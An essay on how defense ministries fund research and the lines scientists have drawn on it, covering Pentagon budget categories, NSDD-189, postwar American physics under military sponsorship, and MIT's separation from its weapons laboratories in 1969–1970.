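# Military Funding and the Limits Scientists Have Set on It: The Record and Its Lessons for AI Researchers

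## What counts as basic research, and where scientists draw the line

Defense ministries pay universities, companies and laboratories to do research. Little of this money reached American universities before the Second World War, but since 1945 it has become one of the main sources of funding for engineering and computer science there, and artificial intelligence developed with its support. Many of the scientists who took the money did not want to work on weapons. In the United States, Japan and Germany, scientists, universities and occasionally legislatures have tried to separate the research they wanted from the weapons work that the same sponsor paid for.

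Scientists who set limits on military-funded work have to decide which work they will do and which they will refuse. The most familiar distinction is between basic research, which seeks knowledge with no specific application in mind, and applied research, which in a defense budget means research directed at a recognized military need. The US defense budget assigns each a code number.

### How the Pentagon pays for research

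The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) accounts for half of all federal spending on research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Each year Congress appropriates the money to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, and to defense-wide agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Those with research money publish solicitations, or calls for proposals, on topics they choose. Scientists apply, and the funder judges each proposal on its scientific merit and its relevance to military needs.

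Budget officials also sort the money by type of work, into eight categories numbered 6.1 to 6.8. The sums below are what Congress enacted in the regular budget for fiscal year 2026, from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). RDT&E stands for research, development, test and evaluation.

| Code | Category | What it pays for | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge with no specific product in mind | 2.35 | 1.6% |
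| 6.2 | Applied research | New knowledge for a practical military aim | 7.16 | 4.9% |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and trial systems for field experiments | 12.09 | 8.3% |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes for current or near-term needs | 31.95 | 22.0% |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of whole systems | 29.87 | 20.6% |
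| 6.6 | Management support | Running the rest | 10.47 | 7.2% |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Mostly upgrades to systems in the field or near production | 49.90 | 34.4% |
| 6.8 | Software pilot programs | Buying and modernizing software | 1.13 | 0.8% |
| | Total | | 144.92 | |

Basic research (category 6.1) gets less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget. That budget arguably includes much that scientists would not call research. The National Science Foundation's survey form for Pentagon spending (NSF, 2026) excludes categories 6.7 and 6.8 from "R&D conduct" and describes 6.7 as non-experimental work. Without those two categories, basic research's share rises to 2.5 percent.

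Basic research's share is also falling. A separate budget law of 2025 added $65.5 billion for fiscal 2026, of which $49.5 million went to basic research. For fiscal 2027 the department asked Congress for a regular budget 51 percent larger than the year before. The request cut basic research by 9 percent, to $2.14 billion, and applied research by 15 percent, to $6.09 billion. Basic research would then make up just under 1 percent of that budget.

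Sums that are tiny relative to the defense budget can keep a university department going. Universities received $1.56 billion of 6.1 money in fiscal 2022, nearly half the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon also supplied 46 percent of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences, and 58 percent in electrical and communications engineering.

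### The researcher's aim and the funder's purpose

The White House budget office sets a definition of basic research for all federal agencies, and NSF reprints it in its survey. Basic research is work undertaken "primarily to acquire new knowledge" of the foundations of phenomena. Researchers may have broad applications in mind, but not a specific one. In the example given, a study of how plant genomes change is basic, while an effort to optimize the genome of one crop species is not. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but toward a specific practical aim. The distinction depends on the researcher's purpose, and an older Pentagon definition explicitly made "the primary aim of the investigator" the test.

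The Pentagon's later wording also refers to the funder's needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of basic research* (2012) describes basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind" and includes fields of science "related to long-term national security needs". The Code's *Administration and Support of Basic Research by the Department of Defense* justifies the funding on the grounds that basic research leads to superior military technology and trains scientists and engineers for the defense workforce. A researcher can therefore have no application in mind for a project even when the office funding it has a clear one.

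Arthur Laufer gave a simple example in a Caltech essay from about 1970. A university biologist had Navy money for a project titled "Sweat Glands of the Australian Aborigines", and a US senator wanted to know why the Navy should pay for it. The senator was satisfied by the explanation that Aboriginal Australians perspire very little, and that the reason, if biologists could find it, might help with undersea programs, where crews live in confined spaces and removing water vapor is a serious problem.

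The biologist wanted to understand sweat glands, and the Navy wanted drier air under the sea. The work was therefore both basic research, judged by the biologist's aim, and military research, judged by the Navy's purpose. Nothing in the laboratory settles which kind it was, and neither party had to mislead the other.

Laufer concluded that what matters is the nature of the research, not who sponsors it. He argued that anyone can use freely published results. The military had drawn on NSF-funded research, and civilian blood banks stood to gain from the Navy's work on freezing whole blood. In his view, driving Pentagon grants off campus would cost professors and graduate students hundreds of millions of dollars and deny the military very little.

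Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, take nearly the opposite view. They examined 7,187 documents from Pentagon solicitations issued between 2007 and 2023 and argue that calls for basic research still steer scientists toward military ends, because proposals that address defense objectives have a better chance. In their account, the word "basic" mainly lets researchers avoid moral questions about how their work is used. They also argue from the budget that even if basic research were morally exempt, it would be "at best a tiny adornment on a much larger arsenal".

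The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Laufer is concerned with who can use a result and Widder and colleagues with which questions scientists come to ask. Laufer's essay contains evidence for their point. By his time the Office of Naval Research, the Navy agency that had been the main funder of American academic science in the early postwar years, supported only projects it saw as clearly relevant to its mission, though many of the scientists it paid thought of their work as basic. That need not distort research, since the Navy may simply have funded a study of sweat glands that nobody else would have. But it may also have drawn a good physiologist away from another problem, and no definition of basic research can be used to tell which happened.

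Official definitions also leave the boundary vague. Under the Pentagon's current grant rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, applied research "may not be fully distinguishable" from the basic research it grows out of. The National Academies' *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) proposed dropping the phrase about having no applications in mind and asking instead whether the knowledge has "the potential for broad, rather than specific, application". Reviewers could then have judged the work itself rather than the scientist's intentions. The Pentagon kept its phrase, and a 2024 call for faculty fellowships still quoted it. Some budget lines within 6.1 are also named for military subjects, such as "Electronic Warfare Basic Research", which accounts for $94.9 million of the Army's $525 million for 6.1 in fiscal 2026.

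### NSDD-189 and the freedom to publish

Whether scientists may publish is a separate question from why someone pays them. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, some of it from universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that technology was leaking by many routes, and that open university research was a minor one. On September 21, 1985, the administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

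The directive covers "fundamental research", a wider term than basic research. It means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and to industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control over such work at a university, the funding agency can impose it only by classifying the work, which restricts the results to people with a security clearance. The agency must decide whether to classify the work before it makes the award, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not leave the work unclassified and still demand the right to hold back the paper, except where restrictions are "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

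Universities were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from the time, warned of a loophole in the directive and the accompanying memorandum to the cabinet.

NSDD-189 still stands. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it "still-current" in March 2026. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, reported that the Pentagon had reaffirmed it in guidance of August 2025. Under that guidance, officials presume that 6.1 work is fundamental, and that 6.2 work is too when it takes place on a campus. US dual-use export controls, which cover technology with both civilian and military applications, likewise exempt technology that arises in fundamental research, as long as the scientists intend to publish and have accepted no security or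 proprietary restrictions. A university that signs away the right to publish may therefore need a license before a foreign student can work on the project.

However, the statutes around the directive have multiplied. Defense laws for fiscal 2025 and 2026 restrict Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to AAU, another university association. Early in 2026, the Pentagon's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a further security program for fundamental research. The White House's August strategy, *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), describes American research as open and promises automated security vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some projects. These rules affect whom scientists may work with more than what they may publish.

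NSDD-189 protects the openness of research whether or not the research has a military purpose. A target-recognition method developed on a campus for an open journal can count as "fundamental," just as a survey of galaxies can.

### Five places to draw the line

A scientist who draws the line by type of research accepts 6.1 money and refuses the categories below it in the table. A university gives up little by doing this, but the line depends on a label that the funder assigns. The label also suits the people who receive the money. In *An Ethical Evolution* (2015), a book review for American Scientist, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin writes that reports such as Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier* of 1945 encouraged scientists to play up "basic" research so that they could continue pure science "without calling it military work". In 1969 Congress used much the same line to opposite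 effect, with a law that limited Pentagon research money to projects with a direct military purpose.

Scientists who draw the line at secrecy refuse classified research, and usually any contract that lets the sponsor hold back a paper. This rule is the easiest to check because the terms are in the contract. It keeps the campus open to students and foreign colleagues, but it doesn't restrict unclassified research that contributes to weapons.

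Other universities have drawn the line by place, keeping weapons work off the main campus but allowing it in a separate laboratory with its own managers and often its own site. MIT and Stanford did this after the protests of 1969. However, people and ideas can still move between the laboratory and the campus.

Scientists can draw the line at a single program. They refuse money for a project they consider wrong or unworkable but can still accept other defense funding. In the 1980s, thousands of American scientists pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. They had to agree only about missile defense, not about the military in general.

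The last kind of limit, on permitted use, restricts what may be done with the results. Some German and Japanese institutions have civil clauses, which commit them to doing research only for civilian and peaceful purposes, and some AI companies have limited what military customers may do with their models. A company can write its limits into a contract and monitor how the customer uses the system, but researchers who publish a paper can't control its use in this way.

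Carnegie Mellon University uses several of these lines together. It gets 42 percent of its research money from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. By default, its policy requires research to be free of publication limits (secrecy). It lets restricted military work go on in "semi-autonomous units" (place) and allows for exceptions in academic departments. Its computer science school has also distinguished weapons from "non-weapons" research (use). These rules set some limits, but they still allowed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, which counted as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had put no weapon on it.

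### Three questions for each case

The wording of a limit on military funding is a poor guide to how it worked in practice. One test is whether it changed who took which money. A pledge signed only by people who would never have applied does not change where the money goes, and a ban on one campus may just send the contract to another.

Published research can't be kept completely separate from weapons, because any engineer can read it. A fairer test of the protected work is whether its contracts, staff or stated goals tied it to a weapon, and whether the scientists knew.

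Whether the funding changed scientists' choice of research problems is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it requires a comparison with research that nobody did. Historians can look at what scientists proposed before and after the money arrived, what funders turned down, and which fields grew or shrank when budgets changed. A line may hold on the first two questions, with every paper open and no one building a weapon, and still fail on this one because the field spends a generation on the problems that interested its sponsor.

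## American physics on military money, 1945 to 1960

From 1945 the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, paid for most of the research that physicists did at universities. No law or pledge kept that research separate from weapons work in these years. Only the sponsors' habit of leaving professors alone did, and most physicists trusted it.

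### How the money came, and why it seemed free

Near the end of the war most of the physicists who had worked on new weapons wanted to go back to pure science. Isidor Rabi, a leader of the wartime radar work, was not sure that anyone would encourage or even allow them to, according to Time's *Detour*. The military soon did both. Before the war US universities together had spent about $30 million a year on research. By 1946 the Army and Navy were prepared to spend $135 million to $175 million, Time reported. They were building particle accelerators and signing up astronomers, botanists and physiologists.

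Physicists were arguing that pure research served national defense before the Navy had an office to fund it. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, found that physicists and administrators planned the postwar boom between 1943 and 1945. In December 1944 Edwin Kemble, a Harvard physicist, wrote to the university's president that "our future national safety" called for far more study of the science behind engineering, and that a university could best help by doing pure science. His proposals included a science center costing up to $2 million and $30,000 a year to run the cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator.

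Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in August 1946. Until Congress set up the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, ONR did much of what such a foundation would have done. In *Interview with Hyman Bass* (2025), the mathematician recalls that the military had learned from radar, atomic weapons and cryptography that fundamental research mattered to national security. He says that ONR "really supported basic science" and that NSF copied its culture. NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, also came from ONR. In the 1950s, half of ONR's research and development money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016).

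Physicists who could choose their sponsor preferred the Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began to compete with ONR in the late 1940s and dominated high-energy physics by the mid-1950s, but scientists complained of its red tape and close management. Wang (1995), in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, found from the papers of Stanford physicists seeking a sponsor for a giant accelerator that they privately preferred ONR because it gave universities more autonomy. At Princeton, junior physics professors typically spent half their time on teaching and half on research, and a funding agency, often a military one, paid for the research half. Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, calls the arrangement "comfortable and productive". It let the department employ many more young physicists than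 it could give tenure to.

The sponsors wanted something in return, though they seldom asked for it in a contract. *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides by the historian David Kaiser (2020), quotes an AEC memo of July 1951 on how many accelerators the country needed. It proposed that, if five physicists make an effective team, the AEC should build one machine for every five nuclear physicists who wanted to use one, or two a year for as long as the international situation stayed as it was. The formula took no account of the scientific questions the machines might answer. The AEC wanted trained, contented physicists, and it got them. In 1953, three quarters of the new physics PhDs who had finished their degrees with AEC support went to work for the AEC.

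### What the 96 percent counts

The best-known measure of military influence on physics comes from the historian Paul Forman, who calculated that defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. These figures are often described as the military's share, and Kaiser's slide labels them that way, but in the accompanying lecture Kaiser (2020) explains that they include the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Pentagon's share alone was therefore smaller. The AEC was formally a civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex but also built most of the large accelerators.

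The figures are also limited to basic research in physics, mostly at universities. They leave out industry, other sciences and projects to build specific devices. They show that the part of physics furthest from weapons had almost no sponsor other than defense agencies, but they do not establish that defense money supported 96 percent of American science, or even of all the work American physicists did.

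The defense share of funding for basic physics rose in the four years after NSF was created in 1950. Over the fifteen years from the eve of the war, the budget for basic physics grew by a factor of 25. If 98 percent of that budget came from defense agencies, all other sources together supplied about half as much as the whole field had received before the war, and thousands more physicists would have had to share it. A physicist who turned down defense money in 1954 was also giving up access to most of the field's equipment and assistants.

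### Norbert Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a prominent mathematician at MIT, nonetheless refused to give an engineer a copy of a wartime paper for use in a guided missile project. Wiener had done war work on communication and control, and would soon found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The engineer worked for Boeing, according to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006). The Atlantic Monthly printed Wiener's reply in January 1947.

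In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) acknowledged the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He therefore did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

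Wiener's argument about missiles is the weakest, because a missile can also be aimed at a bomber, but his argument about trust doesn't depend on it. He knew that his refusal would not stop the project, since the paper belonged to the government and the engineer could ask for it there. He called his protest pro forma and was glad of the chance to raise the issue. He also admitted that he was censoring his own ideas, which was in tension with his complaint that military secrecy was stifling science. He answered that he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part.

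Critics raised the inconsistency at once. In *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist weekly, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but of limited use, and conceded that opponents with lower moral standards had the stronger logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, later objected more broadly that "even the simplest calculation in the purest mathematics can have terrible consequences", so no field is a safe retreat. He inferred that theoretical research should be kept separate from the moral problems of its application. The same premise could equally support Wiener's view that scientists must watch who gets their results.

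Few scientists followed Wiener. Bridger (2011) reports in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that Leo Szilard, who had helped start the atomic bomb project, and a handful of others moved into biology, medicine and similar fields, while most physicists and chemists rejected the idea. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had expected as much. Groves said that after six months of freedom nearly all the rebels came back to government research "because it was just too exciting". The account reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group adds that Groves was simplifying, because only a minority had been perfectly free to choose.

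Wiener's refusal changed his own work. According to Triclot, he left computing, where most of the money came from military or related agencies, and worked on prostheses for disabled people. He attacked what he called "Megabuck Science", in which administrators divide up the work and keep the parts separate to preserve secrecy. In a lecture reported in Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he warned that the scientist's new importance endangered intellectual health, because wartime urgency had swept up young people who were not yet in a position to work freely. But he changed his mind about withholding results. He decided that others would soon reach the same ideas and might care less about the consequences, so it was better to publish and to warn. He had tried to limit how his work was used, but found that a single author could not enforce such a limit.

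### The illusion of autonomy

Forty years after Wiener objected to what the military would do with physics and mathematics, Forman asked how the military had changed physics itself. His article *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) traces the science of masers and lasers back to its sponsors. Forman argued that military money had turned physicists toward devices and techniques and away from trying to understand nature for its own sake. He wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had" (quoted in Kaiser) and that they enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy".

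Forman's argument holds even if no one gave physicists orders. A program officer can fund the proposals that look useful and decline the rest, and every physicist who wins a grant will feel free because they proposed the work themselves. Forman supported his argument with numbers, and Kaiser lists budgets, the membership of the American Physical Society and the papers at its meetings among them. Kaiser admires the article but faults its analysis as "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how a sponsor's money affects a physicist's ideas.

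The historian Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 in *Cold war and hot physics*. He accepted that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but pointed to the range of work they funded. Particle physics flourished, as did the branches closest to weapons, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics, and physics as a whole became more diverse. Physicists also gained influence, including access to the White House through a science advisory committee in 1951. By his account, most of them welcomed the arrangement, especially after the Korean War began.

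The reply also includes the logical objection that a historian who calls postwar physics distorted needs an undistorted physics to compare it with, and none exists. Physics in any period is whatever physicists do at the time, and prewar physics had patrons too.

Neither historian's main evidence can show whether physicists were following their own curiosity or their sponsors' interests. Budgets and memberships would have grown in the same way in either case. The physicists' contentment proves little either, because people under an illusion of autonomy would also be content. Some physicists were candid about the connection between their field and national security. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) told fellow physicists that a great part of American physical research over the previous fifteen years had related to national security "in one way or another".

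The logical objection is sound against anyone who believes in a pure physics, but a historian can study the effect of military money without that belief. Comparing physics under different conditions, such as in countries with large and small defense budgets, can show how much the money changed the field, even if nobody can say how the field should have developed.

Kaiser made this kind of comparison for the teaching of quantum mechanics. In the 1930s American examiners asked students to discuss the puzzles of the theory, such as the role of the observer. By the 1950s they asked for standard calculations, and reviewers praised textbooks for leaving philosophy out. That looks like Forman's turn to technique, but Kaiser found no link between the style of a department's courses and where its students went to work. Class size did make a difference. Graduate courses of the mid-1950s that spent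 around 13 percent of their material on interpretation averaged 13 students, while those that spent under 3 percent averaged 39. Textbooks in Western Europe, where universities had little enrollment pressure after the war, kept long philosophical sections. Britain and Canada had an enrollment boom like the American one, and their textbooks changed in the same way.

The evidence here supports Forman's claim only in an indirect form. The government wanted more physicists for national security, and crowded classes left no time for open questions. Large enrollments also affected hiring. In the mid-1950s a Berkeley committee decided against a theorist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. No sponsor had objected to the research, but the committee held that such work did not supply thesis topics for a large body of students.

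### Lasers and nonlinear optics

Forman chose masers and lasers because the military was involved with them from the start. A maser amplifies microwaves by making molecules emit in step, and a laser does the same with light. Charles Townes and his group at Columbia University had a working maser by 1955, in a laboratory that received Army Signal Corps money, according to a history from the optical society Optica. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* traces the work to research on millimeter waves, which officers and physicists wanted for different reasons. ONR staff had the idea for the first international conference on quantum electronics and invited Townes to chair it, Physics Today reported in March 1960. In July 1960, Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories announced a working laser.

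Money followed quickly. By 1964 the Air Force's research office counted more than 500 groups at work on lasers. *How the military responded to the laser* (Physics Today, 1988) reports that "Defense at the speed of light!" became a slogan among contractors. The research also served basic physics. In 1958 Townes's group used masers to repeat a classic test of relativity, so a grant for a military technique also paid for one of the decade's better experiments on Einstein's theory.

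Nonlinear optics, which grew out of the laser, is a better test of Forman's claim because it looks like pure science. In ordinary light, the electrons in a piece of glass or crystal shift in proportion to the light's electric field, and the light that comes out has the same color as the light that went in. Laser light can be strong enough to break this proportion. Physicists write the material's response *P* to a field *E* as a series:

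*P* = ε₀(χ₁*E* + χ₂*E*² + χ₃*E*³ + …)

Here ε₀ is a constant, and the coefficients χ depend on the material. Only the first term matters for weak light. In a strong field the squared term matters too, and squaring a wave that oscillates at one frequency gives a wave at twice that frequency. In 1961 Peter Franken and colleagues at the University of Michigan sent red laser light through quartz and detected a trace of ultraviolet at exactly half the wavelength. The cubed term makes a material bend strong light more than weak light, so a powerful beam can focus itself and break up.

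Nonlinear optical effects interest anyone curious about light and matter, and they also determine whether a beam strong enough to destroy a missile can get through the air intact. In 2015 the historian Benjamin Wilson argued that, as Physics Today summarizes it, the whole field of nonlinear optics grew out of the prospect in the early 1960s of shooting down enemy missiles with lasers. Its founders were professors at elite universities who also did secret work for military contractors such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and Rand, and they moved easily between the two.

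This is stronger evidence than a budget share because it ties particular people and questions to a weapon. It also shows that separating open from classified research did little to keep military questions out of open research. The university papers were unclassified and reported real physics, but some of their questions came from secret meetings on missile defense. Journal readers could not have known this, though the people who wrote the papers did.

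Nonlinear optics might have developed without missile defense. Franken's experiment needed a laser, a crystal and a photographic plate, and other physicists with a new laser would probably have tried something like it. Missile defense more plausibly explains how fast the field grew, who entered it and which effects they studied first. The field also has uses outside missile defense. Most green laser pointers, for example, contain a crystal that doubles the frequency of infrared light.

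### Particle physics and gravity

Particle physics fits Forman's account poorly. Stanford built its Mark series of linear accelerators, which drive electrons down a straight tube, entirely on ONR money. Robert Hofstadter used one in the early 1950s to study how electrons scatter, and shared the 1961 Nobel Prize for it. The work gave the Navy no device. In April 1957 Stanford proposed a machine two miles long that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Wang found that the proposal justified the expense almost entirely by the machine's value to high-energy physics.

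Going through the defense budget, President Eisenhower noticed an item for accelerators and asked what business the military had with such basic research, a question Forman's account would later raise. The AEC, which eventually took on the Stanford machine, usually told Congress that new accelerators kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union and showed that American science was superior. Any important discovery would serve that purpose, so the choice of experiments was left to the physicists.

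The AEC's formula of one machine for every five physicists suggests that it also built accelerators to maintain a supply of physicists. In 1948 its advisory committee said that science required only one accelerator of a new, more powerful class, but the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. Defense officials still thought this way in the 1980s. The essay *Physics Education Research* quotes an evaluation, obtained by the physicist Charles Schwartz, which noted that many weapons scientists had trained on particle accelerators.

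Forman's argument is therefore only partly right here. Particle physicists chose their own problems, so in that sense their autonomy was not an illusion. But he was right that their work had "merely instrumental significance to their military patrons". The wartime laboratories also changed how physicists worked. Galison shows that between 1943 and 1948, physics departments began to adopt the large, centrally directed teams of physicists and engineers that had built radar and the bomb. They did so partly to imitate a success, and before postwar contracts peaked.

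Experimental gravity research is a smaller case, but it fits Forman's argument even less well. In the mid-1950s most physicists saw little to do in the field because they thought general relativity was too convincing to need much testing. Robert Dicke of Princeton came back from a sabbatical in 1955 determined to test it. Until then he had worked on something close to quantum optics, the kind of physics Forman says the military favored. He left it for a subject with no visible military use, and military agencies helped pay for the change.

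Peebles, who joined Dicke's group as a student, reports no attempt by the agencies to steer the group. The students joked that the aircraft companies, which also supported work on gravity, were hoping for antigravity. Peebles was a participant describing one rich department, and he admits to having only a rough idea of why the agencies paid. But the list of Dicke's students' thesis topics before and after the change does not depend on anyone's memory, and it shows that Dicke moved his whole group out of a favored field without losing support.

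ONR last appears in the group's acknowledgments in 1972. The wider arrangement had also ended by then, during the Vietnam War, and Peebles suspects that loud protests against the draft at elite universities contributed.

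## MIT and Stanford separate from their weapons laboratories, 1969 to 1973

Besides doing open research in their physics departments, some universities ran whole laboratories for military work, much of it secret. By 1969 MIT was getting $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other university, according to Time's *Universities*. Only $17 million of that paid for on-campus research, none of it secret. Most of the rest went to two off-campus "special laboratories", the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory. Together they accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969.

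During the Vietnam War, students and some professors at MIT and Stanford demanded an end to this work. Both universities responded by restricting where it could be done, and Stanford also restricted secret research.

### Missile guidance and radar at MIT

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in 1932. It specialized in inertial guidance, which lets a vehicle find its position without outside signals. Gyroscopes track direction, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer adds up the changes from a known starting point. One of the laboratory's engineers compared it to knowing where you are, how fast you are going and in what direction while sitting in a closed closet that someone is moving around.

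The laboratory's systems guided the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris missile. By 1968 its engineers were designing guidance for the next submarine missile, Poseidon, and for MIRV, a system that lets one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Pentagon supplied more than half of its budget. All of its roughly 1,900 employees, including students, needed a security clearance.

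Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT created in 1951 to work on air defense, got 98 percent of its money from the Pentagon. Its staff studied how warheads and decoys appear on radar as they fall back through the atmosphere, knowledge needed for an antiballistic missile (ABM) system. They also developed radar that could detect people moving under jungle foliage.

### March 4

The protest at MIT began over dinner in the fall of 1968, when several physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended. They settled on stopping for one day. Murray Eden, an MIT professor who helped organize the protest, tells the story in Allen's *March 4* (1970), a collection of the day's talks. The students wanted professors to join because of their prestige but found many of them timid. The professors were reluctant to put MIT itself at risk.

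The organizers soon split. The students worked through the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), which wanted MIT to give up Pentagon research money and convert the special laboratories to civilian work. The professors founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. In January 1969, administrators heard that several of the listed sponsors would object to a work stoppage, according to MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969). MIT then agreed to cancel classes for a day of discussion, which made it harder to call the event a strike.

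Bridger reports that on March 4, 1969, audiences often filled MIT's 1,200-seat auditorium, but most laboratories worked as usual. Even a complete research stoppage would have put little pressure on the government. Eden conceded that ending basic research might embarrass officials but would not affect the industry that supplied the war, at least in the short run.

The day's influence on what followed is also easy to overstate. *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review in Bunk, argues that administrators seriously considered forcing out the Instrumentation Laboratory only after students began trying to storm the building later that spring.

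### What the Pounds Panel recommended

In late April MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel led by William Pounds, dean of the management school, to review both laboratories. MIT suspended classified research while the panel met. The panel's 22 members included professors, students, laboratory engineers and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent critic of the war, who flew in from Oxford each week.

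Managers at the Instrumentation Laboratory testified that if MIT stopped its work on Poseidon, Raytheon and General Electric would carry on with multiple warheads at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser who had resigned from his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, also thought that closing the laboratory would not stop the arms race and would probably mean somewhat "inferior guidance for Poseidon". This testimony weakened both the argument that MIT could slow the arms race by withdrawing and the argument that the country needed MIT to stay.

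Lincoln's staff defended the laboratory on different grounds, saying they could show when a weapon would not work and that their tie to MIT let them say so. Joel Resnick, who helped lead the missile defense analysis, said that after his group briefed officials on the planned Sentinel ABM system, there was general agreement that it would not be effective.

Paul Easton, a physicist who had left Lincoln the year before, was less impressed. He said his colleagues doubted the ABM would work and laughed at the congressmen who supported it, but kept working on it. In his account, belonging to the team made people loyal to everyone above them, up to the secretary of defense. Easton was one disenchanted employee, and Pounds cut his testimony short. But his testimony is compatible with Resnick's, because the staff could give candid technical advice and still never question whether they should be doing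 the work.

The panel's members disagreed sharply about the morality of the work. Jonathan Kabat, a graduate student in biology, interrupted a briefing on missile attack and defense to say that it was "depressing the life out of me". A Lincoln employee replied that the first re-entry he saw had made him sick, and that he worked at Lincoln to keep one from happening in a war. David Hoag of the Instrumentation Laboratory's Apollo group shared many of Kabat's concerns but compared nuclear weapons to household garbage, which is unpleasant but which somebody has to take out.

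In reports issued in the spring and fall of 1969, the panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but shift them toward civilian research and open them more to undergraduates. It did not call for an end to defense work or classified research, but it said the laboratories should not build prototypes of weapons except in a "grave national emergency". Under that rule, work on Poseidon had to stop at once, and Lincoln should have handed over its people-detecting radar when it was ready for testing. A standing committee of faculty, students and laboratory staff would advise MIT's president on new contracts.

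Members agreed about Poseidon but split over aircraft that take off and land vertically. Most defended the research because such aircraft might speed travel between cities and were far from production. Chomsky objected that the military would use them mainly to put down insurgencies in countries under American influence. Both sides might have been right, and a rule about prototypes could not settle the disagreement because it does not cover who will use the finished product.

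Chomsky's larger disagreement was with the majority's statement that a university should not make collective judgments on military policy. He replied that such judgments were "inescapable" and that MIT had already made one by accepting the contracts. He wanted MIT to refuse any work on multiple warheads, ABM deployment or counterinsurgency, and to give a committee the power to review every contract over $50,000. The majority also made judgments when it called for an end to Poseidon, though it presented them as judgments about what suits a university.

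### Why MIT kept Lincoln and gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory

The faculty voted 450 to 11 in October 1969 to try the panel's plan. Johnson announced that the contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not continue, and warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it could not find enough civilian money, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). The plan satisfied neither the laboratory nor the radicals. MIT replaced Draper as director with Charles Miller, a civil engineer, and Draper told reporters that he had been fired. He said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?"

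The standing committee judged contracts by criteria that included national importance, civilian potential and distance from any particular weapon. Laboratory staff reportedly called it the "morals committee". Sternhell (1969) reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that the November Action Coalition, a group of Boston-area radicals, cited a private memo to Johnson as proof that the conversion plan was "nothing but a fraud". In November, 375 coalition members blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours until police dispersed them.

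On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed the Draper Laboratory. He said that neither the laboratory nor its sponsors would accept the limits on its work, and that MIT had no right to damage the laboratory by insisting on them. Outside observers thought that MIT had also failed to find enough civilian money. The Boston Globe (1971) reported that the laboratory contributed $5 million a year toward the university's general costs, which made the decision expensive for MIT.

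Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, said MIT kept Lincoln because its work was "not so close to the hardware". Bridger adds that Lincoln had a reputation as a source of criticism of the ABM, while the Instrumentation Laboratory was helping to build a very unpopular weapon. She also cites Lincoln's location in suburban Lexington, which let MIT move its remaining classified research there and keep the Pentagon contracts.

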